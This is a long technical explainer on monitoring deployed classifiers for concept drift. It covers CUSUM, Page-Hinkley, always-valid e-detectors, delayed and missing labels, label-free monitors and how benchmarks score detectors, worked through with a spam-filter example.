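ADWIN and ECDD let an operator choose how often false alarms may occur, but the operator still has to decide what rate is acceptable. The rate cannot be zero, because a detector that never raised a false alarm could never raise an alarm at all. Any sequence of right and wrong answers that the spam filter can produce after the newsletter drift could also occur by chance before it. For example, nine errors in a row are about 20,000 times as likely at an error rate of 0.30 as at 0.10, but a filter that stays at 0.10 will still make nine in a row eventually.

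An instant alarm is also impossible, because a single error is only three times as likely after the drift as before it. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) write in *Beyond boundaries*, a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, that the desire for speed makes a detector "trigger-happy", while too much caution lets a real change continue undetected.

### CUSUM and the Page-Hinkley test

E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, in 1954. It needs the error rate before the drift, p0, and the error rate to look out for, p1. For each new result, it does the following:

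1. Score the result. An error scores ln(p1/p0) and a correct answer scores ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)). This is the log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the result is more likely at the new rate and negative if it is more likely at the old one.
2. Add the score to a running sum. If the sum falls below zero, set it back to zero.
3. Raise an alarm if the sum reaches a threshold h.

With p0 = 0.10 and p1 = 0.30, an error adds 1.10 to the sum and a correct answer subtracts 0.25. While the filter works, the sum loses 0.116 per message on average, so it keeps returning to zero. After the newsletter drift it gains 0.154 per message and climbs to the threshold.

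CUSUM's delay, unlike DDM's, doesn't grow with the length of the stable period, because its sum can't fall below zero. Without this floor, 1,000 stable messages would lower the sum to about −116, and after the drift it would need some 760 messages to return to zero. With the floor, five correct answers cancel a single error.

*Change Detection Algorithms*, a textbook chapter, gives an equivalent form in which the sum can fall without limit and the alarm comes when it has risen by h above its lowest value so far. The Page-Hinkley test in stream-learning software works this way. For each prediction, it adds the error (1 if wrong, 0 if right) minus the old error rate and a small tolerance. With an old rate of 0.10, a tolerance of 0.086 and a threshold of 6.8, it is the same detector as the spam filter's CUSUM with h = 9.2. In practice, the software estimates the old rate with a running average,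 and errors after the drift raise that estimate.

The operator has to choose p1 without knowing what the error rate will be after the drift. With p1 = 0.30, the sum rises on average only if the true error rate exceeds 18.6%, so a drift to 15% would set off an alarm only through a chance cluster of errors. Choosing p1 = 0.20 lowers that minimum rate to 14.5%, but the newsletter drift then takes about 73 messages to detect instead of 60. It is usually better to set p1 near the smallest increase in the error rate worth detecting than near the expected increase.

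### What a longer run length costs

How fast the evidence builds up depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D. In words, D is the average score of one result when the new error rate is the true one, or how strongly a typical new result favours the new rate over the old:

D = p1 × ln(p1/p0) + (1 − p1) × ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, turned this into a law. If the operator sets h to the natural logarithm of R, CUSUM's average run length is at least R, and for large R

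delay ≈ ln(R) / D

Lorden also proved that no detector with the same run length can do better than this as R grows. "Delay" here means the average delay for the least favourable starting moment and the least favourable results before it. In 1986 Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure for any run length, if its threshold gives exactly that run length. Both results assume independent errors and known p0 and p1.

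*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that each result after the change supplies D units of evidence, and the detector has to collect ln(R) units before it stops. The paper monitors a language model's output for the start of a fabricated passage, using 33 measurements per token (a word or piece of a word). It estimates D at 3.5, so with a run length R of 100 the shortest possible delay is about 1.3 tokens. An error stream has only 0s and 1s, and its D is much smaller.

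| Average run length | Delay, error rate 0.10 → 0.30 (D = 0.154) | Delay, 0.10 → 0.15 (D = 0.012) | Delay, 0.10 → 0.12 (D = 0.0021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 | 560 | 3,300 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 750 | 4,400 |
| 100,000 | 75 | 940 | 5,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 90 | 1,130 | 6,600 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds 15 messages of delay for the newsletter drift and about 1,100 for the smallest drift. Halving the rise in the error rate roughly quadruples the delay, so small drifts cause more extra errors before the alarm than large ones. At a run length of 10,000, the newsletters cause about 12 extra errors before the alarm (60 × 0.2), while the rise to 0.12 causes about 88 (4,400 × 0.02).

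The law predicts the added delay from each tenfold increase in run length more accurately than it predicts the total delay. Setting h to ln(R) is cautious, because the real run length is longer than R. For the spam filter, h = ln(10,000) = 9.2 gives a real run length of about 140,000, according to a closer calculation that allows for the sum's returns to zero and its overshoot of the threshold. A threshold of about 6.6 would give a run length of 10,000 and a delay of about 40 messages. The law's error is much larger for the rise to 0.12, where the delay would be about 1,100 messages instead of the predicted 4,400. An operator who wants a particular run length should simulate a stream with the old error rate and lower h until false alarms occur at the intended interval, much as Ross and colleagues did for ECDD's control limit.

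### Choosing the run length from the costs

Suppose a false alarm costs C, drifts come every N examples on average, and each example of delay costs c. With run length R there are N/R false alarms for every drift, so the cost per drift is

C × N/R + c × ln(R)/D

A longer run length shrinks the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where the two changes balance, which is where the derivative is zero:

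−C × N/R² + c/(D × R) = 0, so R = C × N × D / c

For the spam filter, we measure losses in misfiled messages. The newsletter drift causes 0.2 extra errors per message, so c = 0.2. If a false alarm is as harmful as 100 misfiled messages and a drift occurs every 100,000 messages, then R = 100 × 100,000 × 0.154 / 0.2, or about 7.7 million, and the law gives a delay of 103 messages.

| Average run length | Cost of false alarms per drift | Cost of delay per drift | Total |
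|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 12 | 1,012 |
| 77,000 | 130 | 15 | 145 |
| 7.7 million (best) | 1.3 | 21 | 22 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 27 | 27 |

A run length 100 times too long adds about 5 misfiled messages per drift, while one 100 times too short adds about 120. C and N are nearly always guesses, so it is safer to err towards a longer run length. The best setting gives only about one false alarm for every 77 drifts, which is far stricter than the settings for which Ross and colleagues published control limits, where run lengths range from 100 to 1,000.

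The formula is a starting point. It assumes one size of drift, though a rise to 0.12 would call for a run length of about a million. It assumes that the replacement ends the damage, which it won't if the labels have merely become noisier. It also treats every false alarm as equally harmful, although a replacement trained on very few examples may do harm for a long time. If the formula gives a run length of a few hundred or less, the law for the delay is too rough to rely on. The time needed to train the replacement doesn't affect the choice of R, because it adds the same loss per drift whatever R is.

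### Tests that hold at every moment

Repeating a test at every message, as DDM does, gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a standard confidence bound designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound was wrong at that rate when checked once, but its error rate soon rose far above 10% when it was rechecked after each new result, for up to 1,000 results.

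Always-valid tests avoid the problem, and they are easiest to understand as a series of bets. Someone starts with one unit of play money and stakes all of it on every message. An error triples the money and a correct answer multiplies it by 7/9. If the filter's error rate is 0.10, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the money is not expected to grow. Statisticians call each multiplier an e-value, a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 when nothing is wrong. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) sets out the guarantee, based on an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939, that if nothing is wrong, the chance of the money ever reaching 1/α is at most α. If the alarm is set at 20 units, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

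This is much stricter than a limit on the average run length, and it makes a single bet much slower to detect drift. Over 1,000 stable messages the bettor loses nearly everything, and after the newsletter drift it then needs about 780 messages to reach 20 units.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, place a new bet of one unit at every message and raise the alarm when all the bets together are worth at least R. This makes the average run length, the mean number of messages before a false alarm, at least R. While nothing has changed, the expected total value of the bets is at most the number of units staked, which equals the number of messages. Since the total is at least R at the alarm, the average number of messages before it must also be at least R. CUSUM is closely related, since its sum is the logarithm of the value of a single bet that restarts from one unit whenever it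 falls below that.

Shin and colleagues also describe a compromise in which later bets start with smaller stakes, and all the stakes add up to at most one unit. This limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the filter's age. For a filter meant to run for years and be retrained after each alarm, a lower limit on the average time to a false alarm is usually a better target.

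E-detectors do not require independent errors or an exactly known old error rate. The bets above require only that the chance of an error, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 0.10. The batches of near-identical messages described earlier violate this condition, because one error makes the next almost certain.

In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) attached an always-valid monitor to models that kept adapting while they forecast five real data streams. With α at 5%, about 7 of the 135 runs should have raised an alarm if the monitor's assumptions held, but all 135 did. Replacing the monitor with e-detectors made no difference. Some of the alarms may have been correct, since the real streams may have drifted. But the whole system also raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data with no drift, whereas the same monitor on independent random scores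 did so in at most 1 of 60. The adapting model's scores had broken the monitor's assumptions. A frozen classifier avoids this feedback from adaptation, though its errors can still cluster.

Han and Qu recommend counting a monitor's alarms on data without drift before relying on its guarantee. For a spam filter, the team could run the detector on a few months of stored results in their original order, then again after shuffling them. Shuffling removes both clusters and drift, so if the detector raises many alarms on the original results but few on the shuffled ones, the team should look for clusters before attributing the alarms to drift.

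### Ignoring harmless changes

A detector that reacts to every change, however small, will sooner or later find one that doesn't matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas let the operator name a tolerance and raise an alarm only when the error rate has clearly risen by more than that. Their method has three parts:

1. From labelled test examples, compute an upper bound on the model's original error rate.
2. After each new label, compute a lower bound on its error rate in service. This bound comes from a confidence sequence, a range that is built to contain the true rate at all moments at once, with a stated probability.
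3. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If the spam filter erred on 10% of 1,000 test messages, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 12%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm goes off once the error rate in service is clearly above 17%. A rise from 10% to 12% should never trigger it, so the detector no longer has to catch the drifts that were hardest to detect.

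Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on a network that reads handwritten digits, using images distorted in several ways and allowing a 10-point rise in the error rate. Only shifting the digits within the image was consistently harmful, though it looked like the mildest distortion to a human eye. In a second test, on photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest fog consistently raised errors enough to justify an alarm. A detector that monitored the images instead of the errors could have raised alarms for all of these changes.

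Like DDM, the basic version uses the average error rate since monitoring began, so it is slow after a long stable period. If the newsletter drift follows 10,000 good messages, that average takes about 5,400 more messages to reach 17%, and the lower bound takes longer still. The remedy Podkopaev and Ramdas point to is to start a new test at every message and raise an alarm when any test does. The guarantee then becomes an average run length of at least 1/δ, where δ is each test's chance of a false alarm. Drifts that only just exceed the tolerance remain slow to detect. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), which applies a related method to the same problem, smaller rises in the model's average loss take longer to detect.

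### Warnings and cool-down periods

The cost formula also applies to two-level alarms. A false warning usually costs little. If it costs a hundredth as much as a false alarm, and each example of delay costs the same at either level, the best run length for warnings is a hundredth of the one for alarms. For the newsletter drift, the warning then comes about 30 messages before the alarm. A CUSUM chart also gives a rough date for the drift without a warning level, since the last time the sum was zero is usually close to the start of the climb.

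After an alarm, many teams ignore further alarms for a fixed period so that one disturbance doesn't set off several replacements. Suppose the run length is 10,000 messages and this cool-down lasts 1,000. The detector then spends about 9% of its time in cool-downs after false alarms. If the sum keeps running during a cool-down, a drift that begins in one is detected about 440 messages later than usual on average. This adds 40 messages to the average delay over all drifts, a large increase on the normal delay of 60. A cool-down of 200 messages would add only about 1.

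A cool-down has to block the response as well as the alarm. In Han and Qu's system, each alarm made the model adapt ten times as fast, and the boost faded over the next 50 steps. During a difficult stretch of the weather data, new alarms came every 5 to 10 steps, so the boost never fell below eightfold. One of the three forecasting models had a peak error 12 times what it was without the monitor, and the other two broke down completely. Han and Qu traced most of the damage to a partial reset of the model's internal estimates, which each alarm also triggered. C is clearly large here, so the formula calls for a longer run length or a gentler response.

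### Many detectors and many subgroups

Suppose a company runs 20 filters that each process 10,000 messages a day, and each has its own detector with a run length of 10,000. The company will get about 20 false alarms a day. Raising each run length to 200,000 cuts this to one a day, and the newsletter drift then takes about 20 more messages to detect. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the run length, the correction adds little delay for large drifts, but it adds about 1,400 messages for a rise to 0.12.

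If a team monitors 20 subgroups of one filter's users and the subgroups don't overlap, each message updates only one detector, so there are no more false alarms per message than with a single detector. If the team also splits the mail by language and by device, the groups overlap, so each message updates three detectors and false alarms are up to three times as frequent.

Giving each user group its own detector is worthwhile when a drift affects only some users. Suppose the newsletters matter to one group, which receives 5% of the mail. The overall error rate rises only from 0.10 to 0.11, and a detector tuned to that rise needs about 17,000 messages at a run length of 10,000. The group's own detector needs 60 of the group's messages, which arrive within about 1,200 messages overall. The overall detector is much faster if every group drifts at once, so it makes sense to run both and double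 each run length. Doubling adds fewer than five messages to a detector's delay.

Several detectors can also share one alarm. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that the average of several e-values is a valid e-value, even if they depend on each other. A team could therefore average the play money of ten monitors and keep the original threshold. If only one monitor responds to the drift, its money has to reach ten times the threshold, which takes another 15 messages for the newsletters.

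Knowing which filters have drifted is harder than knowing that some filter has. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that a long run length doesn't make the first report trustworthy, because if no filter has drifted, the first alarm is false however late it comes. They propose limiting the ratio of the error to the average time spent monitoring. For example, a team that expects to monitor for 10,000 steps and accepts that 10% of the filters it reports may not have drifted would set the limit at 0.1/10,000 per step.

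With 20 filters, their simpler procedure reports a filter when its e-detector reaches 20 divided by that limit, or 2 million, which takes about 94 messages for the newsletter drift. Their second procedure lowers this threshold when several filters show evidence of drift together. If ten have drifted, each e-detector needs to reach only 200,000, which takes about 15 fewer messages. In their simulations with fixed drift times, this procedure reported more of the real changes, and reported them sooner, than a CUSUM procedure adjusted for the number of streams and the time elapsed. The second procedure requires e-detectors that remain valid when the decision to stop depends on all the streams, which a separate guarantee for each filter doesn't ensure.

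## Watching for drift when true labels arrive late or never

The delay of about 60 messages for the newsletter drift assumes that the team learns the correct answer to every message at once. Suppose instead that staff label a random 2% of the mail, and that each label arrives 5,000 messages after the prediction. The detector still needs about 60 labelled messages from the new concept. It takes 60 / 0.02 = 3,000 messages to collect them, and the last label arrives 5,000 messages later, so the alarm comes after about 8,000 messages. By then the filter has made 8,000 × 0.2 = 1,600 extra errors, instead of 12. In general,

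delay ≈ labelled examples needed / share of examples labelled + label delay

Labelling 10% of the mail instead of 2% cuts the time needed to collect the sample from 3,000 messages to 600, but the alarm still takes 5,600 messages because the labels arrive 5,000 messages late. Labelling the 2% sample within 500 messages cuts the total to 3,500 with no extra labels. A spam team can have its staff label faster, but a lender has to wait months to learn whether a loan defaults.

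*A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) shows the effect of label delay on an artificial stream of 100,000 examples with an abrupt drift every 25,000. A group of models reset its members whenever ADWIN signalled a change. When every label arrived 10,000 examples late, ADWIN detected the drifts about 10,000 examples late. Accuracy stayed below 50% for long stretches, which is worse than guessing on a problem with two equally common classes.

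### Choosing which examples to label

When labels arrive late, the measured error rate is out of date. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that it is also biased if the model's decision or the label itself affects which labels arrive or when.

Biased labels can hide a large rise in the error rate. Suppose the spam filter's labels come only from readers who report spam in their inbox. The filter sends all the newsletters to junk, so the detector never receives labels for them. Spam makes up 10% of delivered mail both before and after the drift, so the measured error rate stays at 10% while the true rate triples. A bank has the same problem if it sees outcomes only for the loans it grants. The remedy is to label a random audit sample of all the mail, including the junk folder.

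Running a separate detector for each folder catches the drift sooner with the same audit. The error rate in the junk folder rises from 10% to 50% after the drift, and a detector tuned to that rise needs about 18 labels. Half of the audited messages come from junk, so the alarm takes about 36 audited messages instead of 60, with no more false alarms per audited message overall.

The timing of labels can also distort the error stream. Krempl and Spiliopoulou (2013), in *Learning from Evolving Feature and Label Streams*, point out that the delay may depend on the label. If readers report mistakes within a day, but the team counts a message as correct only after a month without complaints, almost all the labeled messages from the past month are ones the classifier got wrong. The team should wait until a message's month is over before giving its result to the detector, even if a reader has already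 reported a mistake.

Teams that can label only a few examples often choose the ones the classifier is least sure about, because these improve it the most. Labels chosen this way can miss drift. Suppose staff label only messages with scores between 0.45 and 0.55, and readers start to want the mail that scores above 0.9. The filter's error rate rises from 10% to 18%, but none of the labelled messages come from the affected range. Krempl and Spiliopoulou call this "self lock-in" and recommend sampling from the whole range of inputs. *Time to Retrain* (2024) raises a related objection, that methods selecting examples by one particular metric can stop working when the data or the model changes.

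Labelling extra messages after a warning can shorten the delay a little. Suppose the warning level has a run length of 100 audited messages, against 10,000 for the alarm. After the newsletter drift, the warning comes after about 30 audited messages, or 1,500 messages of mail. If staff then label every new message, they get 60 more labels almost immediately, and the first term of the delay falls from 3,000 to about 1,560. False warnings could add up to 60% to the labelling work. The same number of labels used for a larger audit, covering 3.2% of the mail, would cut that term to 1,875, so labelling after a warning has only a modest advantage over a larger audit.

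A second model can make each audited label more informative. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which raises an alarm only when the error rate has clearly risen by more than a tolerance. Their version works as follows:

1. An auxiliary model, such as a language model, guesses the label of every unlabelled message. Comparing the filter's verdicts with these guesses gives a provisional error rate.
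2. On the audited messages, compute the filter's error rate twice, once with the true labels and once with the guesses. The difference measures how far the guesses mislead.
3. Add this difference to the provisional rate.

Suppose the auxiliary model labels the newsletters as wanted mail, in line with readers' current preferences. Its labels disagree with the filter's on 25% of the mail. On the audited messages, the true error rate averages 5 points higher than the auxiliary model's estimate because of the flipped labels, so the corrected estimate is 30%. The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the auxiliary model's guesses are, and the limit on false alarms still holds. Good guesses make the estimate less noisy. In this example, each true label gives about as much precision as two would without the guesses.

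Zhang and colleagues allow the deployed model's own predictions to serve as the guessed labels. This doesn't help with a plain error rate, because the predictions always match the guesses and the provisional rate is always zero.

### What a monitor can measure without labels

If no labels arrive at all, a monitor can use only the inputs and whatever the models compute from them.

The simplest monitor compares recent inputs with a reference sample from a time when the model worked well. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is a common choice. For each value, it computes the share of each sample that lies at or below that value, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. With 500 messages in each sample, a gap of more than about 0.12 is significant at the 0.1% level. The test handles one feature at a time, and running it at that level on 428 independent features would give a 35% chance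 of at least one false alarm per check.

The same test works on the model's outputs, either its predicted labels or its confidence scores. This takes only one test however many features there are, and the test is unaffected by changes in features the model does not use. The reference sample can stay fixed or move forward in time behind the recent sample. A moving reference adapts to the new data, so during a slow drift the two samples may never differ enough for the test to detect it.

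*STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) monitors the disagreement between two models. The deployed classifier, called the teacher, labels its own training inputs, and a second model, the student, is trained to reproduce those labels. After deployment, both models label every input, and an ordinary detector such as the Page-Hinkley test monitors their disagreements as if they were errors. The student has learned to imitate the teacher only on inputs like those in the training data, so the two should disagree more when unfamiliar inputs arrive.

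The Discriminative Drift Detector (D3) checks for drift by training a simple classifier to tell inputs in an older window from those in a recent one. It labels each input "old" or "new" according to its window and tests the classifier on examples held back from training. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the two windows look alike. If its performance passes a threshold, D3 signals drift and starts again with new windows.

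The table shows what each monitor would measure on the spam filter. The spam campaign is the harmless one that pushes 80% of messages above 0.5. In this example, the student's cut-off is 0.52.

| Measurement | Before | Newsletter drift | Spam campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap between old and new scores | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Share of mail sent to junk | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Average confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
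| Student and teacher disagree | 2% | 2% | 3.2% |
| Accuracy of D3's classifier | 50% | 50% | 65% |

None of these measurements can detect the newsletter drift, because they are computed from the inputs alone, and no threshold or amount of data can fix this. The campaign is harmless, but it changes every measurement except confidence. Larger samples make such false alarms more likely, because they make smaller harmless changes statistically significant.

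### Which drifts the inputs can reveal

Žliobaitė (2010), in *Change with Delayed Labeling*, explains when a change can be detected before the labels arrive. If p(x) and p(y|x) both change, the drift matters and is observable. If only p(x) changes, the drift is observable but does not alter the correct decision rule. If only p(y|x) changes, the drift matters but is unobservable. Krempl and Spiliopoulou conclude that a detector without labels raises false alarms when only p(x) changes and misses the drift when only p(y|x) changes.

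Even in the first case, an observable change in the inputs may have little to do with the change in the labels. If the spam campaign happens to start in the same week as the newsletter drift, a monitor will raise an alarm, but in response to the campaign. If the campaign had started a month later, the alarm would have come a month later too. The size of the input change doesn't indicate the size of the damage either.

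Virtual drift can also be harmful, as when mail moved into the gap between 0.5 and 0.6, where one filter had seen little training data.

Some label-free methods still try to detect real drift. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* proposes tracking changes in p(y|x) "vicariously" through the trained classifier. This can filter out input changes that don't affect the classifier, but it detects real drift only if the inputs change too. New kinds of malware usually change the inputs, but a change in readers' opinions of newsletters doesn't, and fraudsters have an incentive to make their payments look ordinary.

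### Estimating the error rate from unlabelled data

Several methods estimate the error rate itself, so they do not need to react to harmless changes. Each needs an assumption about what has stayed the same.

**Confidence.** A calibrated classifier is right on, for example, 90% of the verdicts to which it gives a probability of 0.9, so its average confidence is an estimate of its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues note that label-free monitors with guaranteed false-alarm rates assume calibration to fill in the missing labels. This assumption, which they say is difficult to check, fails under the newsletter drift.

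If p(y|x) has not changed, old labelled examples remain correct and only their proportions are out of date, so the team can correct for the drift by **reweighting** them. Suppose the team kept 1,000 labelled test messages for the filter with its cut-off at 0.6. About ten fall in the gap, and the filter misclassifies nine of them. When 30% of new mail lands in the gap, the team can give those ten messages 30% of the weight and predict the true error rate, 34%, before any new label arrives. The estimate depends on very few messages, though, and with eight errors among the ten it would be 31%.

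Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, add that the same change in the inputs can have different causes. Suppose half of the mail suddenly has a score of 0. If more harmless mail is arriving, the team can estimate the error rate from old messages with scores near 0, which gives 10%. If a software fault is blanking the scores of a random half of the messages, the team can instead blank half of the scores in its old labelled mail and run the filter on the result, which gives 30%. The difference between the two rates is also the expected gain from repairing the fault. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates of both current performance and the gain from repair. To use the method, the team must know which mechanism changed, and the inputs alone may not reveal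 this.

**Class frequencies.** *Label shift* is a change in how common each class is, while the inputs within each class follow the same distribution. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) uses the example of a classifier that diagnoses dengue from measurements such as temperature and white blood cell count. During an outbreak, more patients have dengue, but those who have it show the same symptoms. Suppose the classifier misses 30% of dengue cases and wrongly flags 5% of other patients. If the share of patients it flags rises from 11.5% to 31%, the share with dengue must have risen from 10% to 40%, and the classifier's error rate from 7.5% to 15%.

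This is real drift, because the same symptoms now indicate dengue more often, and unlabelled data are enough to detect it. But the method works only when its assumption holds. The assumption fails in the newsletter drift, where some mail that used to be spam is now legitimate, so legitimate mail no longer looks as it did. The method would still estimate from the unchanged junk folder that half of all mail is spam, when the true share is 30%.

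**Disagreement among plausible models.** Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, present D3M, which has no connection with D3. It trains a neural network whose last layer is a probability distribution over many possible layers, all consistent with the training data. It then works in two stages:

1. Before deployment, take many samples of ordinary inputs. On each, draw a set of alternative last layers and record the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the main model.
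2. In service, compute the same maximum on each batch of new inputs. Raise an alarm if it exceeds, for example, 95% of the recorded values.

For the filter with the gap in its training data, plausible cut-offs range from 0.5 to 0.6. They disagree on at most 1% of ordinary mail but up to 30% once the mail moves into the gap, so D3M correctly raises an alarm. For the well-trained filter, plausible cut-offs might range from 0.49 to 0.51. The harmless spam campaign raises the largest disagreement only from 1% to 1.6%, a change too small to distinguish from chance in a batch of a few hundred messages.

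Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M detects harmful shifts and resists false alarms from harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the shift and the true labels. They report low false-alarm rates and competitive detection on medical records and images. D3M would also raise an alarm if mail moved into the gap and the filter's cut-off happened to be in the right place. Like the other label-free monitors, it cannot detect the newsletter drift.

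*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proposes a similar safeguard for PFNs, neural networks pre-trained to make predictions on tables of data. It combines a test for whether the inputs have shifted with a test for whether the shift is harmful, and raises an alarm only if both tests are positive. On unchanged data, the false-alarm rate is at most the lower of the two tests' rates. Once the inputs have shifted, no absolute limit on false alarms is possible, but adding the second test can only remove alarms. The paper describes harm without a detectable input shift as possible but rare in practice, and it relies on a theoretical link between input shift and uncertain predictions. That link is of little help in estimating how often people change their minds while their inputs stay the same.

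### Tests on real data

*A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) tested seven label-free detectors on eleven real data streams. Only one stream, 52,848 recordings of insects in a trap, had stable periods and drifts at known positions. The experimenters produced its five abrupt drifts by changing the temperature. The table gives results for four detectors, each with the setting that scored best on a combined measure of delay, misses and false alarms.

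| Detector | How it compares old and new inputs | Drifts missed | Mean delay | Mean distance between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | Trains a classifier to tell them apart | 60% | 92 | 20,664 |
| SPLL | Checks how well new inputs fit a model of the old ones | 20% | 133 | 5,185 |
| BNDM | Tests each feature separately | 0% | 146 | 4,927 |
| IBDD | Averages the squared differences | 40% | 211 | 2,451 |

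D3 had by far the best combined score, although it missed three of the five drifts. The measure divides the distance between false alarms by the detection delay, so D3's rare false alarms outweighed its misses. An operator who must not miss a drift would prefer BNDM.

These results are probably better than an operator should expect. Lukats and colleagues used the known positions of the drifts to choose the best of about three dozen settings for D3, which an operator without labels couldn't do. Poor settings were common for some detectors. UDetect, which monitors the spread of each feature, raised no alarm in 45% of its runs, and OCDD, which counts outliers, raised alarms at fixed intervals in 38% of its runs. The insect stream also suits these methods because its inputs record wingbeat frequency, which changes with temperature.

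Cerqueira and colleagues tested STUDD on 19 streams, and in one of them the drift was much harder to detect. The task was to predict whether demand for rental bikes would be high or low. They scored each method by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. STUDD and two monitors of the model's outputs scored 0.02, the same as a model that never changed. A detector with access to all the labels scored 0.31. Tests on individual features reached 0.33, but only by triggering retraining almost continuously, which used labels for 98% of the stream. On 13 of the 19 streams, these feature tests used labels for more than 90% of the data, which amounts to retraining on a schedule.

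### Using an input alarm to request labels

A drift alarm raised without true labels can be a good reason to check a model, but not to replace it. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) applies this idea in a detector that obtains true labels only after a label-free test has signalled possible drift.

In the earlier example of mail moving into the filter's gap, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with samples of 500 messages would respond after roughly 425 messages. If staff then immediately label 200 new messages, they should find about 68 errors instead of the usual 20 or so, and the team can confirm the drift after about 625 messages. A 2% audit whose labels arrive 5,000 messages late would take more than 7,000 messages.

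The newsletter drift never triggers such a request, so the random audit has to continue as well. Over 20,000 messages the audit uses 400 labels, and each harmless input alarm uses another 200. If there are more than about two harmless alarms in that period, checking them uses more labels than the audit, and the team would do better to raise the input test's threshold or use those labels for a larger audit.

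## Choosing a detector: what benchmark tests show

Published comparisons of drift detectors give sharply different results. The Page-Hinkley test was one of the two best detectors in a 2023 comparison and one of the worst in another from 2026. Much of the difference comes from how the testers counted alarms and which classifier the detectors monitored.

### How testers score alarms

To score a detector, testers need a stream in which they know where each drift starts. They count an alarm as a detection if it falls within a set window after that point. Cerqueira and colleagues close the window a fixed number of examples after the drift ends, so any alarm during a gradual drift counts.

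Suppose the newsletter drift starts at message 10,000 in a stream of 20,000, and the window is 1,000 messages long. A detector raises alarms at messages 4,000, 10,060, 10,400 and 15,000. Testers would usually report some of these measures:

- **Recall** is the share of drifts detected, which is 100% here.
- **Delay** is 60 messages, or 0.06 of the window. Dividing by the window length makes streams with different windows comparable.
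- **False-alarm rate** is the number of alarms outside the window per unit of time. Two in 20,000 messages is 0.1 per 1,000.
- **Precision** is the share of alarms that are correct.
- **F1** is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

Precision depends on how the tester counts the alarm at message 10,400, which repeats an alarm for a drift already detected. Cerqueira and colleagues count it as correct, which gives 2/4, or 50%. Counting it as false gives 25%. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, leave repeated alarms out, which gives 1/3. F1 for the same four alarms therefore ranges from 0.40 to 0.67. Iovine and colleagues also use "false-alarm rate" for the share of counted alarms that are false, two thirds here, so the term can mean a frequency in one paper and a proportion in another.

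Precision also depends on how often drifts occur. If a detector catches every drift and has an average run length of 10,000 messages, then 20,000 stable messages between drifts produce two false alarms per drift, and its precision is 33%. With a million stable messages between drifts, its precision is 1%. An operator whose filter rarely drifts should expect much lower precision than a benchmark reports, even if the detector behaves as it did in the test.

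Mean delay is misleading on its own because testers usually average it over detected drifts only. If a detector misses nine drifts out of ten and catches the other after 20 examples, its mean delay is 20 examples.

### Injected drifts in real data

Synthetic streams have known drifts but unrealistic data, and real streams usually have the opposite problem. Cerqueira and colleagues combined the two by injecting drifts into seven real datasets:

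1. Shuffle the dataset, which removes any drift it already contains.
2. Pick a random drift point between 50% and 80% of the way through.
3. From that point, alter the examples according to one of four rules, either all at once or with a probability that rises to 1 over a transition.
4. Run a Hoeffding tree on the stream with test-then-train evaluation, and let the detector monitor it.

They ran 50 trials for each dataset and drift type. One rule swaps labels, so examples of one class take the label of another, which is real drift with unchanged inputs. The other rules shuffle the order of the features, drop some examples of one class to make it rarer, or drop every example in which one feature is above its median.

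For each detector, Cerqueira and colleagues tried 30 random combinations of settings on six datasets, then tested the one with the best F1 on the seventh. This avoids the common mistake of tuning and testing a detector on the same stream. The table gives the average F1 for abrupt drifts. ABCD is a detector based on Bernstein's inequality that monitors errors, and ABCD(X) is a version that monitors only the inputs.

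| Detector | Labels swapped | Features permuted | One class rarer | Feature values filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| STEPD | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| ABCD | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| HDDM-A | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| ADWIN | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| STUDD | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| RDDM | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| DDM | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
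| Page-Hinkley | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
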